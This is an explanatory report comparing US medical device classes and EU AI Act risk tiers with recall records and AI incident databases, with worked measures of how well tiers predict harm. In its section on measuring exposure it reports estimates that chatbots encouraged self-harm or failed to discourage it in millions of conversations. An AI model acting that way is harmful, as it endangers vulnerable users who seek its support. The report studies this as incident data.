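# Do risk tiers for AI systems predict where harm occurs? Evidence from medical device classes, recalls and AI incidents

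## What risk tiers are and how a product is put in one

A risk tier is a legal category that a product enters by the time it goes on sale and that determines its maker's duties. The United States sorts medical devices into tiers, and the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does the same for AI systems. An American firm can usually sell a crutch without prior official review, but the maker of a pacemaker must first send the regulator evidence that often includes clinical tests. Under the AI Act, makers of software that ranks job applicants will have many duties, while makers of spam filters will have almost none.

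Lawmakers and regulators put products in tiers before there is any harm to look at, based on what kind of product each one is and what its maker sells it for. By the time injuries or complaints arrive, the tier has already determined which products an outside expert examined, which tests firms paid for, and which products reached the public on the maker's word alone. In that sense a tier is a forecast of where serious harm will occur. If serious harm mostly comes from products in the lower tiers, then either the wrong products got the most scrutiny or the tiers serve some purpose other than prediction. US recall records, which go back decades, allow a test of the forecast for medical devices, and databases of AI incidents now allow a rougher test for AI.

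### Inherent risk, residual risk and controls

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

A pressure cooker illustrates the terms. Steam builds up under its sealed lid, and a burst can scald anyone nearby. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has one million cookers and each is used 200 times a year. Suppose also that a cooker with no safety features bursts once in 100,000 uses, and that each burst costs €10,000 in treatment and lost work. Without safety features, there would be 2,000 bursts a year, causing €20 million of harm. This yearly harm is the cookers' inherent risk, the harm to expect without any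 controls.

Controls are the duties that a tier triggers. For the cooker, they might be a relief valve, a lid that locks under pressure and a laboratory test before sale. If these cut the rate to one burst in 10 million uses, the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls, is 20 bursts and €200,000 of harm a year.

Regulators choose a tier largely by inherent risk, but an injury record shows residual risk. If corkscrews, with no controls, injured 50 people a year, they would look worse than the cooker on the record alone, even though the cooker is the product that needed the valve. This problem affects any comparison between tiers and recorded harm.

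The probability of harm depends on which event one means. The chance that a cooker bursts in any single use may be only 1 in 10 million, but with 200 million uses a year, at least one cooker somewhere in the country is almost certain to burst. Estimating the yearly probability therefore requires knowing the exposure, meaning how much people use the product, which can be counted in units, patients, users or decisions. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, make the same point about AI. A single interaction with a system seldom causes harm, but harm from some interaction over a year is far more likely because the chances add up across people and over time. Their example is social media, where one post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but many posts together may affect it a good deal.

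### How a medical device gets its class

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three tiers set by Congress. *A Critical Balance* (Hall, 2011), testimony to a Senate committee, describes the steps. Hall, a University of Minnesota law professor, was also counsel to a national coalition concerned with the 510(k), one of the routes to market, and much of the testimony defends that route against its critics. This section draws on Hall's account of the procedure, which stays close to the statute and regulations.

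Classification begins with the device's intended use. The regulation requires the FDA and its advisory panels to consider who will use the device and under what conditions, including those that the maker's labelling and advertising suggest. They also weigh the device's probable benefit to health against probable injury, and consider its reliability.

Regulators assign risk classes to types of device, not to individual products. Expert panels review the data on a type, and interested parties can comment. Hall put the number of types at roughly 1,800, of which 26 still awaited a proper classification in 2011 and continued to go through the 510(k) route in the meantime. A firm with a new catheter therefore looks up the class for that type of catheter instead of assessing the risk of its own product.

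The type then has one of three device classes, and the legal test for each is which controls would give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness:

- Device class I holds the types for which general controls are enough, such as rules on labelling, manufacturing and quality systems. Crutches, tongue depressors and scalpels are here.
- Device class II holds the types for which general controls fall short but special controls make up the difference. Special controls include performance standards, patient registries, surveillance after sale and guidelines on what clinical data to submit. Angioplasty catheters are an example.
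- Device class III is for the types that need more than this, among them heart valves and pacemakers.

None of these definitions names an amount of risk. A device class records a judgment about which controls suffice, so it depends on the controls available as well as on the danger. If experts write a good performance standard for a hazardous type of device, the FDA can move that type from device class III to device class II, provided it finds that the special controls give the required assurance. The device would be exactly as hazardous without controls as it was before. (Recalls have classes too, and they run in the opposite direction, with a class I recall the most serious.)

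Implants and devices that support or sustain life go into device class III unless the FDA and the panel specifically decide that a lower class is adequate. By statute, a device with nothing comparable on the market also starts in device class III. The top tier therefore includes new devices that may not be dangerous, as well as devices with known dangers.

A device's class largely determines what review it needs before sale. Most device class I products are exempt. Most device class II products need 510(k) clearance, which requires the applicant to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Most device class III products need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness, often from clinical testing, and detailed information on manufacturing. However, some higher-risk device class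 I products must go through the 510(k) process, and some device class II products need a PMA.

A firm that makes an angioplasty catheter slightly longer than existing ones names one of them as its predicate and describes the differences. It shows that the new catheter meets the special controls for that type of device, and submits bench tests and, if the FDA asks for them, clinical data. The FDA examines any new use or new technology, and it cannot clear the catheter if the change raises a new issue of safety or effectiveness. A moderate-risk product with no predicate can instead leave device class III through the "de novo" process, in which the FDA decides whether special controls would be adequate for it.

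According to Hall, the 510(k) route rests on the reasoning that once the FDA has found a type of product safe and effective for its use, sufficiently similar products are safe and effective too. That inference depends on the safety and effectiveness of the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. By law, a device can no longer serve as a predicate if it was taken off the market at the FDA's initiative or if a court found it misbranded or adulterated. Hall's list of exclusions does not include devices withdrawn by their own makers.

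### How an AI system gets its tier under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, shows a pyramid with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Gasiola and colleagues count only three, because legal scholars dispute that "limited risk" is a separate level. The legal text is easier to follow as a sequence of tests. The firm applying them is usually the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name.

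The first tier is prohibited practices. Article 5 bans nine by the Commission's count, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026, banning AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material. Some bans apply however unlikely the harm is. Others depend on the case. For example, exploiting a person's vulnerabilities is banned only where it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Some bans also have exceptions for certain purposes. Employers generally may not use AI to read the emotions of staff, but the Act allows it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues interpret this exception as a move from unacceptable to high risk.

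If no ban applies, the provider checks Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. A system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before the product goes on sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component and excluded products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

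Under the Annex I route, whether AI software inside a medical device counts as high-risk depends on how older EU device law classifies the device, so any error in that classification carries over. The effect of the high-risk label also varies by product. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B of the annex, which include cars and aircraft. Lawmakers intend to add equivalent requirements to the laws for those sectors.

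Annex III lists uses in sensitive areas, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding on credit, identifying people remotely by their biometric data, and helping judges interpret the law. A system with a listed use is also high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3).

That exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of something a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives some of the Commission's examples,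 such as classifying documents and supplying regulatory references. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

The provider makes this assessment itself, which leaves room for abuse. It must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the documentation, but under the Act the provider doesn't need their approval to use the exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the duty to register but reduced the information providers must enter.

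For example, recruitment software that ranks candidates by predicted performance is high-risk because it profiles them. A company whose software only files incoming applications under the right vacancy number has a good case for the exemption, even if both programs run on the same underlying model.

Some systems carry transparency duties under Article 50. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, mentions chatbots, because people may mistake them for humans, and systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, whose output must be marked. Everything else is minimal risk, and the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct for these systems. A system falls into this tier when its use is not on a list, without anyone having to find that it is safe.

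General-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots and many other products run on, have a separate tier. Additional duties for "systemic risk" apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*).

At every stage, classification depends mostly on the system's intended purpose, which the provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider advertises the system for them.

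| Tier | What puts a system there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Article 5 | Ban | 2 February 2025; the ninth ban, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, Annex III | A listed use, with no exemption | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | A product law on the list, plus third-party assessment | The same, alongside the product law | 2 August 2028 |
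| Transparency duties | Article 50, such as chatbots and synthetic content | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for some content generators already on the market |
| Minimal risk | None of the above | Voluntary codes | No date |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed both dates, chiefly because the technical standards and national bodies meant to support the rules were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

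As a result, no provider has yet had to meet the Act's high-risk duties, and the AI incidents recorded so far happened before those duties applied. This helps in testing whether tiers predict harm, because the incident record should reflect inherent risk more closely than device recalls do. That is less true for Annex I systems, which older product law already controls, and for uses of personal data that EU privacy law restricts.

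The guidelines on how providers should classify their systems are also late. Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue them, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation was extended from 23 June to 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, no final version appears to be out. The final text will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's view.

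### What goes into a tier and what stays out

The American and European schemes differ in their details but take in similar information.

| Input | US device class | EU AI Act tier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Yes, including labelling and advertising | Yes, including instructions, sales material and technical documentation |
| Kind of product or use | Yes; implants and life-sustaining devices default to device class III | Yes; product laws in Annex I, uses in Annex III |
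| Severity of possible harm | Yes, as part of weighing benefit against injury | Yes, in the choice of bans and listed uses |
| Probability of harm | Weighed by type, with no set figure | Mainly in the Article 6(3) exemption, with no set figure |
| Novelty | Yes; no predicate means device class III by default | Not a criterion |
| Exposure | Not among the factors the regulation names | Only when the Commission amends Annex III |
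| Harm already on record | Through reclassification or new special controls | Only when the Commission amends Annex III or the exemption |

The last two rows matter most for prediction. The number of people a product hurts is roughly the rate of harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, but neither scheme uses the number of uses to set an individual product's tier. A hiring tool used by one small firm is in the same tier as one that screens millions of applicants. A chatbot with a billion users can be in a lower tier than both if its provider doesn't market it for any listed purpose and excludes such uses.

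Past harm can change a product's tier, but the process is slow. The FDA can reclassify a type of device when new information arrives, and anyone with a stake in the matter can request it. The Commission can add uses to Annex III. Under Article 7(2), it must then consider how widely a system is used and whether it has already caused harm, with reports to national authorities as one kind of evidence. However, it can only add uses within the areas that Annex III already covers. If systems in another area caused widespread harm, the EU's legislators would have to change the law to move them to a higher tier.

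The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating it in the Act's history, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission guidelines of 2025. Levy and Perl find the same gap in the main American and Chinese frameworks, none of which defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than 10<sup>-9</sup> per working hour. Levy and Perl have a reason to stress the gap, because they are proposing their own statistical certification method, but the text of the Act supports them. Article 9(5) requires a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable" and gives no figure.

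Existing methods tend to leave out numbers by design. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a note from the Commission's research directorate on how applicants for EU research funding should assess threats to fundamental rights. The note advises them to rate the threat to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and not to use numerical scores. It is meant for research projects and is expressly not official EU guidance.

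The missing method matters because "combination" can mean several things. The obvious candidate is expected risk, which multiplies the probability P of each possible harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose one system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm rated 1,000,000 on some scale, and another has an even chance of causing a harm rated 2. Multiplying probability by severity gives both a score of 1. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act treats such cases differently. Its ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places, which has a few exceptions, is based on how grave the intrusion is, not on how often the technology goes wrong. Annex III lists uses whose possible impact is severe, and probability is considered afterwards, when a provider claims the exemption. Under this approach, which they call severity-first,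 the first system belongs in a high tier and the second may not.

They also think that the Act weighs risk against both the benefits of a system's purpose and the cost of regulation to providers, users and authorities. US law similarly has panels weigh probable benefit against probable injury. This is an interpretation, since the legislators never wrote down a formula, but it fits the exceptions to the bans better than expected risk does.

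If products are sorted primarily by how severe their failures would be, the higher tiers should contain the products whose failures do the most harm when they happen, but not necessarily those that fail most often. If benefits and costs also affect the sorting, two products with the same inherent risk can be in different tiers without anyone having made a mistake.

### What tiers are for besides prediction

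Legislators want tiers to provide legal certainty as well as predict harm. A firm has to know its duties while it is still designing a product, before there are any incidents to count, and a fixed list makes that possible. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus justify the new definition of a safety component on the ground that the old one was not clear enough for providers to tell whether it covered their systems. If regulators revised a tier every few months using incident data, it might well follow harm more closely, but firms would find it much harder to plan around. The common complaint that the Act's categories are predefined and rigid, which Levy and Perl take up from the legal scholar Martin Ebers, is partly an objection to the rigidity that comes with legal certainty.

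Tiers also reflect which harms a society will not accept. The recitals describe the practices in Article 5 as both harmful and contrary to EU values. On that view, social scoring would be unacceptable even if it rarely injured anyone, because the objection is to treating people this way at all. The Commission accepted in its impact assessment that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. So a prohibited practice can still be in the right tier even if it hardly appears in an incident database. It may be rare because it is illegal, or its victims may never learn of it.

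Regulators also use tiers to decide how closely to examine each product. Hall's examples of devices range from a tongue depressor to a surgical robot that costs millions of dollars, and a regulator that examined both with equal care would waste effort on the first or neglect the second. When regulators send expert reviewers to one group of products and leave another to its makers, they are predicting that the first group would do more damage if left alone, and they can be wrong. Other uses of tiers depend less on prediction. A government can defend a ban on social scoring without forecasting injuries, and a clear list is useful to firms even if it is somewhat inaccurate.

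## How harm is recorded and how a tier can be scored against it

Testing whether a tier predicted harm requires a count of the harm, and every available count is incomplete. A device injury is recorded only if someone notices it, suspects the device and reports it. An AI failure is usually recorded only if a journalist writes about it. The counts are also less complete for some tiers than for others, which can distort comparisons between tiers as well as the totals.

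### From a device failure to a recall class

In 2023 an FDA investigator inspected the maker of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The law required the maker to report the burns, but it had not done so and had no proper procedure for reporting them. It began a recall in December 2024, nine months after the FDA sent it a warning letter. The case appears in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

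Each burn that met the legal threshold should have led to an adverse event report, a notice to the FDA that a device may have caused or contributed to a death, injury or malfunction. Manufacturers must file one within 30 days of learning of an event. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA, but they normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then has to pass them on. Doctors, nurses and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily.

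Many health workers never report adverse events involving devices. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45% had come across such an event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. These figures give only a rough idea of how much goes unreported, because results varied widely between surveys and the two figures come from slightly different sets of studies.

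Reports also arrive late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day deadline, about 14% arrived late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

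Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on class III devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on class I devices. A researcher who stops counting soon after the events will therefore miss more of the harm in the top tier. However, three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the difference may be due more to a few firms than to the tier.

The reports that do arrive are hard to turn into rates. They go into a public database called MAUDE, whose contents the FDA planned to move to a new system during 2026. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns users not to calculate event rates from the reports or use them to compare devices. The cause of a reported injury may not have been verified, and the database does not show how often people use each device. The number of events is also uncertain,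 because some reports summarise many events. From 1999 to April 2019, the FDA also let some manufacturers file summaries outside the public database, and it has since released them in its *MDR Data Files*.

In nearly all cases the manufacturer decides whether to recall a device, and an adverse event report does not trigger a recall by itself. A recall can mean correcting a device as well as removing it, so an insulin pump may only need a software update. The manufacturer must tell the FDA within 10 working days if it acted to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may present one. A manufacturer that regards a fix as a routine improvement, rightly or wrongly, can therefore leave it out of the record.

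GAO counted 3,934 recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The manufacturer identified the problem in 3,788 of them, or 96%, and the FDA in 145. The FDA formally requested the remaining one. It ordered none, and has not used its power to order a recall since 1992. A recall count therefore depends heavily on how closely firms watch their own products and how readily they act. ProPublica reports that Philips received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines before it began a recall, and did not notify the FDA of them.

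After a recall begins, the FDA assesses the health hazard and assigns a recall class. Its staff consider whether the device has already injured anyone and how serious the danger is for the people most exposed to it. They can rely on the evaluation from an earlier recall if it involved essentially the same defect.

| Recall class | Hazard | Example from GAO | Recalls, fiscal years 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
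| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the wall of the heart | 350 (9%) |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | Joint replacement parts in defective bags, which exposed them to oxidation | 3,468 (88%) |
| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuits labelled with the wrong expiry date | 116 (3%) |

The breathing circuits were labelled with their date of manufacture instead of their expiry date. Anyone who followed the label would have thrown away a usable product, yet the mistake counts as one recall, just as the blood pump recall does. The warming blanket is in recall class II.

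Whether one type of device looks safer than another can depend on which recalls a researcher counts. In GAO's data, orthopaedic devices had more recalls than anaesthesiology devices such as ventilators (500 against 261), but far fewer class I recalls (2 against 93).

A class I recall is still a judgment about hazard, not a count of injuries. It can happen before anyone is hurt if a firm catches a dangerous fault early. Comparing device classes with recall classes therefore checks an early official judgment of risk against a later one, which is much better informed because a specific fault has been found by then.

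One product can also appear several times. In 2022 the FDA warned hospitals about a silicone breathing tube that could block a patient's airway, and that September it classified the resulting action as a class I recall. The manufacturer updated the instructions in January 2024. That July it issued another recall notice, telling customers to stop using the tube. There had been 77 complaints over four years, ranging from poor ventilation to brain injury and death. A study that counts notices will make a product fixed in stages look worse than one withdrawn at once. Counting each product at most once avoids this, but it doesn't distinguish a product with one small fault from one with ten.

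GAO also found that the FDA has too few staff to follow recalls through. Officials said they often skip reviewing manufacturers' progress reports and checking in person that customers have acted, because they prioritize class I recalls and the early stages of recalls. A federal hiring freeze in 2025 kept them from filling three new posts. The FDA missed its three-month target for closure in 74% of the recalls from those five years that it had formally closed. A recall on record therefore shows that a firm found a fault and began to act, but it is weaker evidence of when patients stopped being at risk.

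### From an AI failure to a labelled incident

Outside regulated products such as cars and medical devices, there is no widely used equivalent of the adverse event report for AI. Researchers rely mostly on news reports gathered in two main collections. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works.

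An AIID entry typically starts when a volunteer reads a news story about an AI failure and submits it. Human editors decide whether the story describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group stories about the same event. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them, so its coverage depends a good deal on what those people read.

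The OECD monitor is more automated. It takes clusters of related articles from a news service, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. An incident has led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly have done so. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story published a month later as a second incident.

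This inflates the numbers more for some subjects than for others. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases from the United States in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AIID had 12 matching entries for the same year, but two of them, about patterns of chatbot behaviour, accounted for nearly all of an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The number of entries in either database may therefore be much higher or much lower than the number of events.

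Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) put more effort into merging reports of the same event when building a newer dataset, *RiskNet*. They start from hundreds of millions of news items, keep those that match a list of AI terms, and use a language model to pick out those that describe a specific incident. For each report, the software retrieves up to 150 others with similar full text and up to 150 with similar event details. A trained classifier then estimates whether each pair describes the same event, and the software groups the matches.

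A report must name a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place to be merged reliably. This is much easier for a car crash than for a pattern of unfair loan refusals that was discovered gradually and has no obvious date.

Harms of the second kind are also less likely to reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. Dramatic failures of consumer products pass easily, especially if they happen in English. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. This harm usually doesn't pass, because no single applicant can afford to pursue the matter and the lender eventually replaces the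 model.

Under the EU AI Act, credit scoring and hiring are high-risk uses, while an ordinary chatbot has mainly transparency duties. News-based databases therefore probably undercount some high-risk systems more than lower-tier chatbots. But the same paper suggests that incidents in regulated sectors are more likely to be included, which would make coverage of products such as self-driving cars and medical AI more complete.

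The entries then need tiers, which reporters do not supply. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that passes each AIID incident to a language model. The model first summarises the reports and classifies the type of risk. It then rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, using only the structured facts because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. The tool also assigns each incident to one of the AI Act's four risk levels.

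In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and Mylius advised treating the trends as illustrative. The post gives no error rate for the AI Act labels. They may well be less reliable than the severity ratings, since a system's legal tier depends on the purpose its provider states, which a news story may not mention. A model may also be more likely to label a system high-risk when the news story reports a death. The tier would then seem to predict harm because the harm had influenced the label.

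### The reporting duty in Article 73

The AI Act will eventually create an official record. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
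- infringement of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. They have 10 days for a death, and two for infrastructure disruption or a serious incident that breaches people's collective interests in several member states. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts harm that an AI system causes indirectly, such as when a doctor makes a harmful decision because the system analysed a scan wrongly. The draft would require reports of fundamental rights infringements only where they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale. A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity qualifies, but one unfair rejection probably would not.

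The Article 73 reporting duty does not cover systems in the Act's transparency or minimal-risk tiers. If a spam filter or a customer-service chatbot causes a serious injury, its provider does not have to report it under that article. Makers of medical devices in the high-risk tier report only fundamental rights infringements under Article 73, and report injuries under device law. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report to the Commission's AI Office.

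Because of this reporting rule, a researcher who scored the Act's tiers using only Article 73 reports would find almost all serious harm in the high-risk tier, however much occurred in the other tiers. A fair test needs a second source that covers the lower tiers, such as news, court cases, insurance claims or surveys. The researcher may also be unable to get the reports, since Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no mandate to combine or publish them.

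Few reports are likely under Article 73 before December 2027, because the reporting duty depends on the postponed high-risk rules. *Article 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of the text, still gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date.

### Closer monitoring finds more faults

Harm in the lower tiers can go unrecorded because nobody has to report it. The top tier can also appear more harmful because manufacturers and regulators monitor it more closely. Epidemiologists call this surveillance or detection bias, in which a group that doctors examine more often receives more diagnoses even if it is no sicker.

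Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of products in each of two tiers have a dangerous fault. Makers in the top tier run patient registries and follow-up studies and find 80% of these faults, while makers in the lower tier wait for complaints and find 20%. The recorded rates are 0.8% and 0.2%, so the top tier looks four times as dangerous when the true rates are equal. In general:

Recorded relative risk = true relative risk × (share of faults found in the top tier ÷ share found in the lower tier)

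Relative risk is the rate of harm in one tier divided by the rate in another. If no false alarms enter the record, missing data bias this comparison only when the share missing differs between the tiers.

Medical device regulation could produce such a difference. Surveillance after sale is one of the special controls for device class II, and few device class I products have anything similar. The FDA also uses trends in recent recalls, among other data, to choose which factories to inspect, so product areas with many recalls get more inspections, which can find more faults. The effect of inspections on recall counts can't be very large, since the FDA identified only 4% of the problems that led to recalls in GAO's data. Differences in how closely manufacturers monitor their own devices could matter much more, but recall data alone don't reveal them.

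One partial remedy is to compare only outcomes that are hard to miss. Minor malfunctions are found mainly when somebody looks for them, but a death during surgery usually prompts questions in any tier. If the top tier has a much higher rate of minor faults but a similar rate of deaths, closer monitoring is a likely explanation for the gap in faults. However, deaths are rarer, so the estimates are noisier, and death rates still reflect residual risk, not inherent risk.

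### Measuring how well a tier predicts harm

A hypothetical regulator has two risk tiers. The top tier has 100 products, and 5% of them cause serious harm. The lower tier has 10,000 products, and 0.5% of them cause serious harm. That makes 5 harmful products in the top tier and 50 in the lower one, or 55 in all.

The simplest measure is the rate per product:

Rate per product = harmful products in the tier ÷ all products in the tier

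It treats a device with ten users and a device with ten million users as equals. If the number of uses, users or decisions is known, a rate per exposure is usually better:

Rate per exposure = harmful events in the tier ÷ exposure in the tier

The chatbot study shows how much exposure can matter. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from about 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates, mostly extrapolated from OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. The study's model gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell.

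Two further measures compare the tiers:

Relative risk = rate in the top tier ÷ rate in the lower tier

Sensitivity = harm in the top tier ÷ all harm

To account for exposure in the invented example, suppose each top-tier product has 2,000 patients and each lower-tier product has 20,000. Suppose also that the harmful products injure 400 people in the top tier and 20,000 in the lower tier.

| | Counting harmful products | Counting injured patients |
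|---|---|---|
| Rate, top tier | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% | 400 ÷ 200,000 = 0.2% |
| Rate, lower tier | 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5% | 20,000 ÷ 200 million = 0.01% |
| Relative risk | 10 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 5 ÷ 55 = 9% | 400 ÷ 20,400 = 2% |

Counting patients makes the top tier look more dangerous for each person who uses its products, but makes its share of the injuries even smaller. Both changes occur because the lower tier has much greater exposure.

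The last measure, the AUC, summarises how well the tiers rank products. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful product sits in a higher tier than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(harmful product in the higher tier) + ½ × P(both in the same tier)

An AUC of 1 means every harmful product is in a higher tier than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 55 harmful and 10,045 harmless products, which makes 552,475 pairs. In 49,750 of them, or 9%, the harmful product is in the top tier and the harmless one is in the lower tier. In another 90%, both are in the same tier, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.09 + 0.45, or 0.54, which is barely better than chance even though the top tier is ten times as risky. It is this low because nearly all the products are in the same tier, and the tiers don't rank products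 within it.

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at a small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at a high risk. For example, the risk of Down's syndrome is much higher for each older mother, but younger mothers have most of the affected children because they have far more children overall. This arithmetic underlies what Rose called the prevention paradox, his observation in *Strategy of Prevention* (1981) that a measure which greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

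For tiers, the paradox can be written as a formula. If *s* is the share of products in the top tier and *RR* is the relative risk per product, then:

Sensitivity = (*s* × *RR*) ÷ (*s* × *RR* + 1 − *s*)

In the example, *s* is about 1%. For the top tier to hold even half of the harmful products, its products would have to be 100 times as risky as those in the lower tier, so half of them would cause serious harm. No regulator would leave such products on sale. A small top tier will therefore nearly always have low sensitivity, however well officials choose what goes into it.

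Sensitivity can also be high simply because the top tier is large. If a regulator put 90% of products in the top tier at random, that tier would contain about 90% of the harmful ones, but its relative risk would be 1. Asking whether a tier predicts harm therefore means asking both whether the rate of harm is higher in the top tier and whether most of the harm occurs there. An inspector with time to examine only one of two products needs to know which tier has the higher rate, while legislators need to know the top tier's share of harm to estimate how many injuries its duties could prevent.

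## Recall rates by medical device class

Researchers have argued since 2011 about whether higher-tier medical devices go wrong more often, and the answer has depended on the denominator. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, used no denominator. They took 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had judged capable of causing serious health problems or death, and looked up how each device had reached the market. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, the usual route for device class II. Another 21 (19%) had premarket approval (PMA), the usual route for device class III, and eight (7%) were exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that the regulatory process needed reform. In the same year the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended phasing out the 510(k) route.

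The trade publisher FDAnews reported that the device industry and the FDA both disputed the study's logic (*Industry, FDA Fault Logic Behind 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Study*). It also covered a July 2011 counter-analysis (*Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison*, 2011), which compared the 80 recalls with 16,522 devices that had 510(k) clearance, which gives a recall rate of about 0.48%.

Both figures can be right because 19% is the top tier's share of serious recalls (its sensitivity), while 0.48% is a rate per device in the tier below. Neither shows which tier is riskier, because that comparison also needs a per-device rate for PMA devices. A 19% share of serious recalls would be low if PMA devices made up 40% of the market, but high if they made up 1%.

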